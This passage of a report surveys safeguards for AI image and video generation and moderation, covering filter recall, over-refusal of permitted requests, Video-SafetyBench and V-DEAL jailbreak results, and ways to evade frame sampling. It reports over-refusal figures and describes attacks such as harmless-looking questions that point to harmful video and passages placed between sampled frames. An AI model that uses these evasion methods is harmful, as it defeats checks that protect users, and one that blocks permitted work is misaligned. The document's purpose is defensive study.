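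The tradeoff between safety and allowing permitted requests was steepest for violent, abusive and hateful images. On the testers' examples, safety rose from 0.914 to 0.952, while the share of permitted requests that went through fell from 0.917 to 0.795. OpenAI generally permits violence in art and fiction, so alarming prompts in this category are often acceptable. For erotic content, safety rose only from 0.971 to 0.979, and the share of permitted requests that went through fell only from 0.912 to 0.884.

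For instructions for illicit activities, the safety score on the outside testers' examples was 0.999 both with and without chat refusals. There were only 25 of these examples, however, and a system that fails 10 percent of the time would have about a 7 percent chance of passing all of them. The 309 automated examples are more informative, and on these the score rose only from 0.972 to 0.977 with chat refusals.

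On realistic prompts, the refusals made little difference to either score. A team that looked only at the attack tests would therefore overestimate how much refusals help and how much they hurt ordinary users.

### Two layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a standard mode and a thinking mode, which can reason about a request, search the web and produce several pictures from one prompt. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes safety layers similar to those of the 2025 system. Safety classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A multimodal reasoning model then checks all text and pictures that enter the image tool, and later checks the finished picture.

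OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce violating images. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. For each violating image, OpenAI checked whether the prompt layer would have caught the request and whether the image layer would have caught the result. Thinking mode produced so few violating images at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

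| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outputs, out of all images | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

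The value of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same images as the first. If the two layers made their errors independently, the number of images that both missed would be about

expected misses = N × (1 − r_P) × (1 − r_I),

where N is the number of violating images and r_P and r_I are the recall of the prompt layer and the image layer. In standard mode this gives 685 × 0.228 × 0.127, or about 20. The actual number was 27, so some images were probably hard for both layers. The prompt layer caught 78 percent of the violating images that the image layer also caught, but only 69 percent of those that the image layer missed. The evidence for this overlap is weak, because a difference of seven images is only about two standard deviations. In thinking mode there was almost no overlap, with 56 misses expected and 58 found.

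The image layer alone would have let through 87 violating images in standard mode and 107 in thinking mode. Despite some overlap between the two layers, adding the prompt layer reduced these numbers to 27 and 58.

Both layers had lower recall in thinking mode, but the share of safe outputs was the same in both modes because a smaller share of the images generated in thinking mode were violating. In standard mode, 22.0 percent of images were violating, and the filters missed 3.9 percent of those. In thinking mode, 6.7 percent were violating, and the filters missed 12.5 percent of those. In each mode, slightly less than 1 percent of all outputs were violating images that reached the user.

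OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so it generates fewer violating images before filtering. It probably transforms obvious requests most reliably, which would leave the filters with the harder cases and explain their lower recall. Although the totals are equal, standard mode depends more on its filters. If the filters failed completely, 22 percent of these test prompts would produce a violating picture in standard mode, against about 7 percent in thinking mode.

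The recall figures count only violations that the AI grader recognised. If the grader and the image layer both fail to recognise a kind of violation, those images are missing from both the misses and the total. The safe-output score also ignores wrongful blocks. OpenAI reported over-refusal for 4o image generation but not for Images 2.0, so the Images 2.0 results don't show whether the high score came partly from blocking acceptable images.

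### Results for ChatGPT Images 2.5

Images 2.5 comes in two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the system now analyses an uploaded picture together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. This directly addresses harm that arises from the picture and prompt in combination, although the card has no separate score for such harm.

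OpenAI ran the new models and Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. Each prompt could lead to a safe picture, a block, or a violating picture that the user would see. The table shows all three outcomes for Sunburst, but only the violating pictures for the other two models.

| Policy area | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: violating picture shown | Flare: violating picture shown | Images 2.0: violating picture shown |
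|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

None of the differences in how often the models showed violating pictures is statistically significant, and in some areas they are based on very few images. The extremism percentages, for example, are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, where one picture is 2.56 percent. The clearer change is that both new models produced safe pictures more often, at 77.0 and 79.4 percent compared with 75.2 percent for Images 2.0, and so needed fewer blocks.

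Almost nine in ten sexual prompts ended in a block by the filters, and very few violating pictures got through. Wrongdoing prompts led to far fewer blocks but more violating pictures. Sunburst's estimated recall is roughly 99 percent for sexual content and 78 percent for wrongdoing, calculated by dividing the share of blocks by the combined share of blocks and violating pictures shown. The true values may be lower, because some blocked requests might have led to acceptable pictures. The gap may arise because nudity is visible at a glance, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime can look like any other document or diagram.

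Images 2.0 let through 0.9 percent in OpenAI's April test of standard mode and 1.64 percent in the September comparison. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the settings between the two. Results from different system cards therefore don't reliably show whether image safeguards are improving, and only the side-by-side test supports a comparison. OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts.

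### Biological instructions in infographics

When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it did no tests for severe risks beyond those it had already done for GPT-4o. For Images 2.0, it wrote prompts asking for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and, in a limited number of cases, judged the pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task.

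OpenAI responded by applying the protections it would use for a model with High capability in biology. It already had a policy for biological risk in text, and it wrote a version for images. A text policy is hard to apply to an infographic, which can spread a procedure over labels, arrows, quantities and drawings. Software that extracts the words would recover the labels but might miss the order of the steps or the equipment shown in the drawings.

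The multimodal reasoning model checks everything that enters or leaves the image tool against the image policy, and generation stops if any picture breaks it. The input check matters because a user could upload a partial diagram and ask the model to correct or complete it.

OpenAI tested this monitor on 772 images that fell into the risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its live filters for biological risk in text, but it did not publish the rates. A set of that size is large enough to measure recall well. If the monitor caught 95 percent, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. Precision also depends on how the monitor treats harmless images, such as textbook diagrams of cells, and OpenAI did not describe any in the test.

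OpenAI also uses the monitor's alarms in the review of stored conversations that it carries out for its text models. Human reviewers and reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology look for continuing misuse, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts involved. A series of infographics might reveal more about a user's intentions than a single one.

OpenAI also tested Images 2.5 with the biology and cybersecurity questions it uses for language models. It told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and final answer, then graded the answer by the usual criteria. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached OpenAI's High threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological protections as a precaution.

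The precaution makes sense because a test question measures whether the image model can work out an answer, but an infographic can be dangerous even if the model only presents known information clearly. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 can also research a subject on the web before it draws, so a weak score for the image model alone would not rule out a dangerous picture. The adapted test may underestimate a model that can work out an answer but makes mistakes when it draws long passages of text.

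### Watermarks and provenance data

Developers also mark generated pictures so that people can trace their origin later. One method attaches cryptographically signed data to the file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. The data can record which tool made the picture, how it was edited and who signed the record. Software can check the signature to confirm that the record comes from a trusted issuer.

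This information is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the causes. People can also remove it deliberately. OpenAI has attached this information to its images since 2024. In May 2026, it announced that it was adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, which it later applied to GPT-Live's audio.

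SynthID puts a watermark in the picture itself that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the watermark as designed to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. It carries less information than the signed data, but it may still link a generated picture to its source after a screenshot has removed that data, so the two methods complement each other.

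Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for both signals. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a separate checker in October 2026 that covers Google's tools and those of its partners. Apple's models will join "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

According to OpenAI's help page, a detected signal indicates that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file. It does not show whether the content is false. A real photograph that someone had only touched up in ChatGPT could therefore give a positive result.

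A negative result is even weaker evidence of where a picture came from. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspicious pictures, 500 of them made with AI tools. If the checker covers the tools that made 60 percent of the AI pictures, and the watermark survives in 90 percent of those, it will identify 270. Of the 730 pictures without a signal, 230 come from AI, or almost a third. OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds no signal.

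People must also think to check for a watermark. Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible watermark from its AI pictures, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. The invisible watermark remains, but someone scrolling past the picture will not notice it.

Even a perfect watermark would not stop anyone from making or using a harmful picture. An infographic about a toxin is just as useful with a watermark, and a label does not undo the harm of turning someone's photo into a sexualised image. Provenance is most useful against deception, but it works only for tools whose makers take part. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures have no effect on pictures from other companies' tools. Someone planning a fraud can choose a generator that adds no mark.

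### Google's published safeguards

Google's image models, known as Nano Banana, have many of the same kinds of protections, but Google has published much less about how well those protections work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers Nano Banana Pro, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2. Both list training data filtering, safety training and filters in the finished product. The policies forbid child abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

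Google says its development teams run automated and human evaluations during training, specialists try to get around the policies, and evaluators outside the development team do their own assessment. Google DeepMind says its tests for Nano Banana 2 include child safety, and that every picture carries a SynthID watermark.

Neither card has a safety score for generated images. The Nano Banana 2 card refers readers to the card for its underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash. The automated content safety tests in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cover written answers to text and images, not the images that Nano Banana 2 generates. The table compares what the two companies have published for these models.

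| Question | OpenAI: 4o image generation, Images 2.0 and 2.5 | Google: Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the filters? | Before generation, on uploads and on the finished picture | "Safety filtering" in the product, with no breakdown |
| How many violating pictures do they catch? | Recall by layer for Images 2.0; outcomes by policy area for Images 2.5 | No figure |
| How often do they block permitted requests? | Reported for 4o image generation only | No figure for images |
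| Is the model dangerously capable in biology? | Expert review of pictures for Images 2.0; test answers inside pictures for Images 2.5 | Inferred from tests of related Gemini models |

The last row shows the most important difference. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and found that it reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Since Google expected Nano Banana 2 to perform similarly, it concluded that the image model was unlikely to reach them either. This is reasonable evidence about the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether Google's filters would detect dangerous information in a diagram, which is the problem OpenAI found when it had an expert look at the pictures.

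The question is becoming more relevant to Google's models as their infographics improve. In Google DeepMind's own ratings for factual infographics, the first Nano Banana scored 881 and Nano Banana 2 scored 1,074, or 1,114 with reasoning and web search. Google's list of *Model cards* includes a newer version, Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026.

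## Checking uploaded and generated video

A video is a series of still images, usually with sound, so a team can start with the filters it already has for pictures and speech. Those filters miss some of what a video means when they are used separately, and running the picture filters on every frame would take a lot of computation.

### What video adds to pictures and sound

Some harm in a video is recognizable only from the order of events. One frame may show two men standing close together, and a later frame may show one of them on the ground. Neither frame shows whether he slipped or the other man hit him. A classifier that judges frames one at a time has the same difficulty with a video that demonstrates a dangerous procedure, because each step may look like ordinary laboratory work.

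The soundtrack can also change what the pictures mean. Footage of people running down a street is harmless with commentary on a charity race, but a voice announcing a terrorist attack could turn it into dangerous disinformation. This is combined harm, which comes from the pictures and sound together.

Video also contains far more data. A two-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. At 196 vectors per frame, as in the earlier single-picture example, a model would have to process about 700,000 vectors. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that many models avoid this by taking only 8, 16 or 32 frames from a video and then merging neighbouring vectors, for example by shrinking a grid of 14 by 14 to 7 by 7. Sixteen frames of 49 vectors each make 784 vectors, about 0.1 percent of the full number.

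### Three ways to build a checker

The simplest checker takes some frames from the video and runs the existing image classifier on each. It ignores the sound and the order of events.

A better check also transcribes the soundtrack and gives the transcript and frames to a model that judges them together. This could catch the false report of an attack, but the transcript omits tone of voice and any sounds other than speech.

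The third option is a model that accepts the whole clip, including the sound. It has the best chance of correctly interpreting a sequence of events, but it may not process every frame. Most of the 17 video models that Cao and colleagues list take either a fixed number of frames, between 4 and 100, or one or two frames a second.

### How sampling misses short passages

Suppose a checker takes one frame every g seconds, and a violating passage of v seconds starts at a random point. The chance that no sampled frame falls within the passage is

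P(miss) = max(0, 1 − v/g).

| Length of violating passage | Frame every 1 s | Every 2 s | Every 5 s | Every 8 s | Every 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 98% |
| 2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 seconds | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 8 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Frames to check in a ten-minute video | 600 | 300 | 120 | 75 | 15 |

A model that always samples 16 frames leaves gaps of about 8 seconds between frames in a two-minute video and about 40 seconds in a ten-minute one, so it misses more as videos get longer. Sampling at a fixed rate keeps the gaps the same, but the amount of processing then grows with the length of the video.

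The formula assumes that the passage appears at a random point in the video. An uploader who knows the sampling times could place the passage between them, so a checker should vary those times. The checker can also sample a frame after every cut, which would catch a short inserted clip but not a brief event within a continuous shot.

Checking more frames of a video creates more chances for a false alarm, as in a long voice call. *Two Frames Matter* (2026), a test of seven video generators including Kling and Seedance, counts a whole video as unsafe if a single frame is. Suppose a filter uses the same rule and wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000. It would block about 1.5 percent of harmless 15-second clips if it checked one frame a second, but 30 percent if it checked all 360 frames at 24 frames a second. The second figure is probably too high, since neighbouring frames look alike, but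 a team still can't apply an image classifier to every frame and keep the old alarm threshold.

A model can also overlook harmful content in the frames it does receive. Cao and colleagues added violent, criminal or pornographic clips to 200 ordinary videos, then asked five open models whether the videos contained such content. When a four-second clip replaced part of the video, the models' average miss rates ranged from 93 to 100 percent. With 16 frames sampled from a two-minute video, gaps between frames would account for only about half of those misses. When the researchers laid the harmful clip transparently over every frame, so that every sampled frame included it, the models still failed to report it in 76 to 100 percent of cases.

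The cause seems to lie partly in how the models use the visual information they receive. When tested separately, one model's image encoder recognised harmful videos much more often than the complete model did. A small classifier that works directly on the encoder's output might therefore be more reliable than asking the model about the video. The five models Cao and colleagues tested date from 2024 and none is closed, so current models may do considerably better.

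### Harmful requests that come with a video

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will answer a harmful question about a video. It contains 1,132 generated ten-second videos, each with two questions. One states the harmful intent openly. The other replaces the harmful words with a reference to the video, such as "the device shown in the video", so that the question looks harmless by itself.

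The team gave 24 models 16 frames from each video. A language model rated how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5. Instead of using only its final rating, the team weighted each possible rating k by the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to it:

score = Σ k · p(k).

An attack counted as successful if the score was above 2.85, the threshold that agreed most often with human judgments, at 91 percent of cases.

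The openly harmful questions succeeded 39.1 percent of the time on average, while the harmless-looking ones succeeded 67.2 percent of the time. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models, with separate figures for questions about indiscriminate weapons.

| Model | All topics: openly harmful | All topics: harmless-looking | Weapons: openly harmful | Weapons: harmless-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
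| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 24% | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 43% | 8% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22% | 62% | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25% | 78% | 11% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41% | 74% | 47% | 83% |

The overall figures partly reflect a category called specialised advice, which Liu and colleagues describe as low-risk. It accounts for about five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's eight percentage points on openly harmful questions. The weapons figures, which are more relevant to severe misuse, show the same pattern.

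Much of this weakness comes from images in general, not from video specifically. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave harmful answers to 66.9 percent of the harmless-looking questions when shown one frame and 77.2 percent when shown 64. Across the models, video raised the attack success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points compared with still images.

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated why harmless-looking questions work so well. They tested six small open models on 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, including Video-SafetyBench. With harmful videos, replacing openly harmful questions with harmless-looking ones raised the average attack success rate from 35.8 to 48.3 percent and cut refusals from 53 to 14 percent. The models still understood the videos. When asked to describe them, they chose the right labels 91 percent of the time on average, and every model did so at least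 81 percent of the time.

The researchers then looked for a signal of refusal inside each model. They took the average internal state for requests that should lead to refusal, μ_refusal, and for other requests, μ_other, and calculated the direction from one to the other:

w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖.

A request's score is its internal state projected onto w, so a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-looking question scored lower than a harmful question in text alone. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, for example, the video request scored 11 and the harmful text question scored 42, while a harmless-looking text question scored −8. In the two Qwen models, the harmful video did not raise the score. Azulay and colleagues found a similarly weak signal with pictures, so teams probably need to train models to refuse in response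 to harmful visual content.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tested an easier fix. They instructed the models to identify harmful content in the video before deciding whether to answer, which cut the attack success rate from 48.3 to 0.8 percent. Liu and colleagues tried a more general safety instruction on another model, InternVL2.5-78B, and it cut the rate on Video-SafetyBench by only 17 percent. The explicit step of looking for harm may explain the difference, but the models and tests also differed. Before using such an instruction, a team should also check how often it makes the model refuse harmless videos.

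Video attacks can be less effective than image attacks. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) scored models from 0 to 100 for safety against two image attacks and two video attacks. LLaVA-Video-72B scored 62.5 and 66.5 against the image attacks, and 41.1 and 70.6 against the video attacks. Results from MUSE and Omni-SafetyBench suggest that newer closed models are more vulnerable to requests split between media than to complete requests moved into a video.

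### Models as video moderators

A team could also use a general multimodal model as the checker. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, tested this at Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. They collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 to check for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers judged that 823 of the videos belonged in the category they were being checked for.

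The team used only the first 60 seconds of each video. The Gemini models received the video file itself, while the GPT and Llama models received frames that software had chosen at changes of shot. All received the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

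F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Moderator | F1, text only | F1, all media | Precision, all media | Recall, all media | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.83 | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | $28 |
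| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | $974 |

Text alone did surprisingly well, probably because 89 percent of the risky videos showed the risk in more than one medium. A video about whisky usually mentions whisky in its title or commentary. Someone trying to get past a filter would avoid such clues, so these results probably greatly overstate how well text alone would catch deliberate misuse.

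The pictures helped most with death, injury and military conflict, where they raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.91. They did not help GPT-4o in that category, where its score went from 0.77 to 0.76 and it missed 36 percent of the risky videos. Yet images accounted for $381 of GPT-4o's total cost of $419. A team should therefore measure how much the pictures help its own model apply its own policy before paying to process them. The larger models were not worth the extra money here either, because GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did at least as well overall as their larger versions.

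Human reviewers were clearly more accurate than any model, but they cost about 65 cents a video, compared with about 2 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The accuracy comparison may favour the humans somewhat, because the correct labels came from the reviewers themselves, and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their decisions. In one case, every model correctly classified a video about a fictional serial killer as death and injury, and the senior colleague had to correct the human reviewer.

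The models often made mistakes because of a single word. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The models were generally worse with languages other than English.

More than half of the videos in this test were risky, so precision was higher than it would be in ordinary use. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged roughly 23 percent of the harmless videos, as calculated from its precision and recall. If only 1 percent of uploads broke the policy, about 4 percent of the videos it flagged would be actual violations. It could still be a useful first filter, with people or a more precise model checking what it flags.

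### Sora 2's checks and block rates

OpenAI has published the most detailed results on checking generated video. Its Sora 2 model, released in September 2025, generated video with speech and sound effects. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes much the same layers of checks on prompts and outputs as OpenAI used for 4o image generation. The output checks covered video frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene.

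The scene description may help identify events that no single frame makes clear, if the model that writes it detects them. Sora's checks also had an advantage over checks on live speech, because the system could finish checking a clip before the user saw any of it.

To test the checks, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 that tried to fulfil every request. It graded the resulting videos and measured how many unsafe ones the checks blocked and how many acceptable ones they let through.

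| Policy area | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content using a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The checks caught nearly all the self-harm videos but also wrongly blocked 5.4 percent of the acceptable ones, the highest share in the table. Violence had the lowest block rate, with about one unsafe video in 20 getting through. Because OpenAI measured these rates on finished videos, they don't include requests that the prompt check would have stopped earlier.

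The card doesn't include the number of frames the system sampled or the length of the violating passages, so readers can't tell from the results how well the system caught brief violations. Sora's clips were short, which makes dense sampling practical. A team that accepts hour-long uploads shouldn't expect the same block rates.

### Real people's likeness and consent

A video of a real person is often acceptable only if that person agreed to it, and no frame or transcript shows this. OpenAI therefore relied on rules about who could appear. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. It did not accept video uploads, and OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. Sora 2 also blocked the generation of public figures from text prompts, a stricter rule than for 4o image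 generation.

The rules complement each other. A model may have learned a celebrity's face from its training data, so a name in the prompt can be enough to produce a convincing fake. It usually hasn't learned a private person's face, so restricting uploads removes the easiest way to imitate that person.

A person can consent to appear in a video without consenting to everything it might show. OpenAI added classifiers that checked videos of real people for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI also limited major changes to a person's appearance and tried to prevent embarrassing uses. The Sora 2 system card gives no figure for how often real people appeared without consent, although this was one of the product's main new risks.

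The problem is harder for Google's Gemini Omni Flash because it can edit uploaded video. A user could upload genuine footage of someone and change what the person says. The images would be almost entirely real and the new words might break no rule, so a filter would have little to detect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says the company restricted this ability while it worked out how to offer it safely. The card doesn't describe a consent system like Sora's cameo feature.

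The card also mentions testing by specialists, filters in the finished product and a SynthID watermark. Vercel, which resells access to the model, says the filters check prompts and generated videos and vary by region. The card gives no block rates, so outsiders can't compare Google's filters with Sora's.

### Which generators are still available

Sora 2 is the better documented of the two products, but OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, which used a great deal of scarce computing power (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the last day of developer access (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

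Google still offers its video models. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a new version on 5 November that generates clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30 percent less. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google AI Ultra subscribers can use it in the Gemini app and that free users can try some of its features in Flow and Google Vids. Google also still lists Veo, a separate video model.

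Sora may return under another company. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported the plan in October 2026. According to the summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating with a film-tools startup whose founders include Bill Peebles, Sora's former head of research. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model itself. Most of the protections in the system card, including the prompt checks, output checks and consent feature, were part of the service around the model, so a new operator would have to obtain or rebuild them.

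## Converting media to text or training a multimodal classifier

A team that wants its filters to cover images, audio and video can convert them to text and run its existing classifier, or train a multimodal classifier that takes them directly. Conversion is quicker to set up because it needs no new training data. A multimodal classifier can use information that is missing from a transcript or caption, but only if its training data include enough examples of what it should detect.

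For GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI converted writing in images to text and checked the text. It had found that it could no longer search for jailbreaks with text-based rules when part of an attack was in a picture.

### A notebook page passed through both filters

Suppose a user photographs a page of a handwritten lab notebook and asks "what went wrong here?" The page has a list of steps, a table of quantities, a crossed-out line, and an arrow from one step to a sketch of equipment. The question itself is harmless, so the safeguard's verdict depends on what is on the page.

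A team can convert the page with text recognition, which extracts the writing, or with captioning, in which a model describes the picture. The table shows what a classifier would typically receive in each case.

| Part of the page | After text recognition | After captioning | Multimodal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of steps | The words, with some errors | "Handwritten notes" | The writing itself |
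| Table of quantities | The numbers, perhaps in the wrong order | "A small table" | The numbers in their rows and columns |
| Crossed-out line | Missing, or typed out as if it still counted | Probably missing | The line and the crossing-out |
| Arrow and sketch | Nothing | "A sketch of some equipment" | The sketch and the step it belongs to |

If the written steps in the image spell out a forbidden procedure, text recognition is probably enough. The text classifier should receive the recognised words together with the user's question, because the combination is a request for help with the procedure. If the notes are abbreviated and most of the meaning is in a sketch, the text classifier receives fragments that could come from any laboratory.

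The last column lists the information a multimodal classifier receives, though the classifier may still misread it. In complex scientific images, GPT-4V sometimes missed characters, overlooked mathematical symbols and failed to recognise where things were or what the colours stood for. Newer models read images much better, but classifiers are often small models, which may not read them as well.

Even a perfect reading of the prompt sometimes does not show whether a request is acceptable. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, a catalogue page for a classifier from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a photo of several objects. Whether the request is acceptable depends on which object the user means. The page recommends checking the model's response in such cases. This also works well for the notebook, because a useful answer has to name the step that failed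 and explain how to fix it. The answer may therefore give the old text classifier at the output layer more information than the photo could.

### When conversion is enough

Conversion works when the harm is in the words and the software recovers them, as with a neat screenshot or a clearly spoken request. A team can estimate the loss with

recall after conversion = c × r,

where r is the text classifier's recall on typed requests and c is the share of the requests it catches that it still catches after conversion. If r is 95 percent and c is 80 percent, recall falls to 76 percent. The team can measure both by photographing or recording its typed test set and running it through the whole filter. A low c means that better text or speech recognition would help more than a better classifier.

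Captions are harder to test because a picture has no single correct description. A captioning model also selects details without reference to the policy. It might describe the photo in the earlier greeting-card example as "an animal on a lawn", even though the insult depends on the animal being a skunk. The team can instead prompt the model to list every object, label and quantity it can find, but the model then has to recognise the important detail, which is most of what a multimodal classifier has to do.

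Converting media to text has practical advantages that the recall figure doesn't measure. Reviewers can read the text that triggered an alarm, and a change to the text classifier applies to every medium.

Converting media to text fails when the violation is in something the text leaves out, such as a copied voice. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects to transcripts because they lose the sound of speech, and to judging video frames one by one because this loses the order of events.

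Both objections are sound, but the study does not show how much they matter in practice. The researchers did not run a text classifier on transcripts of their audio tests, so they did not compare converting audio to text with classifying the sound directly. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, their 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 89.9 out of 100. Two other classifiers judged 16 separate frames from each video. SafeQwen2.5-VL scored 85.0 and Llama Guard 4 scored 8.2, so on this test the choice of classifier mattered far more than the order of the frames.

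### Using a general model without training

A team can use a general multimodal model as the classifier before training anything. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) used small models such as GPT-5-mini to sort each combination of text and image into one of 45 categories. It then added instructions for that category to the prompt, telling the main model to refuse, redirect or answer.

This almost eliminated harmful answers to plain text requests but did much less against requests that used images. With LLaVA-1.5 as the main model, the attack success rate fell from 37 percent to 0 for plain text. It fell only from 66 to 62 percent for text shown in images and from 87 to 75 percent for combined harm. For flowcharts, it rose from 86 to 90 percent. Each figure comes from about 100 requests, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

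The results don't show whether the classifier or the main model caused the failures, because even a "block" verdict was only an instruction that LLaVA-1.5 could fail to follow. A team that tries this method should enforce the block in software and measure the classifier's recall separately.

### Rewriting the policy and collecting examples

Training starts with the written policy. An image policy has to describe violating pictures as well as requests and answers, as OpenAI's image version of its biological policy does. A rule against helping with a forbidden procedure would have to cover sketches, equipment and partly finished diagrams in the notebook example. It should also list similar pictures that are allowed, such as textbook diagrams and school experiments.

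*ProGuard* (2025) offers some evidence that it helps to write separate violation categories for text, images and combinations of the two. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers assigned violations to the right category less often when the input included an image. The ProGuard classifier, which was trained on separate categories, performed more evenly across input types. But it also had different training data, so the categories may not be the whole reason. ProGuard was still less accurate than general models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

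The next step is to collect violating examples and near misses, which are permitted items that resemble violations. For *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images. A small classifier picked out possible violations, and the team kept an image only if four larger models all agreed that it belonged in the category. Requiring agreement removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes the borderline images a classifier could learn most from, so a team using this method should collect near misses separately.

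Xu and colleagues then improved the policy and data together in a loop:

1. They trained the classifier on the current data and tested it on images held back from training.
2. GPT-4o examined the mistakes. If a mistake involved content that the policy did not define, GPT-4o revised the policy.
3. Three other models and the new classifier voted on whether each image still fitted its category, and the team dropped those with low scores.
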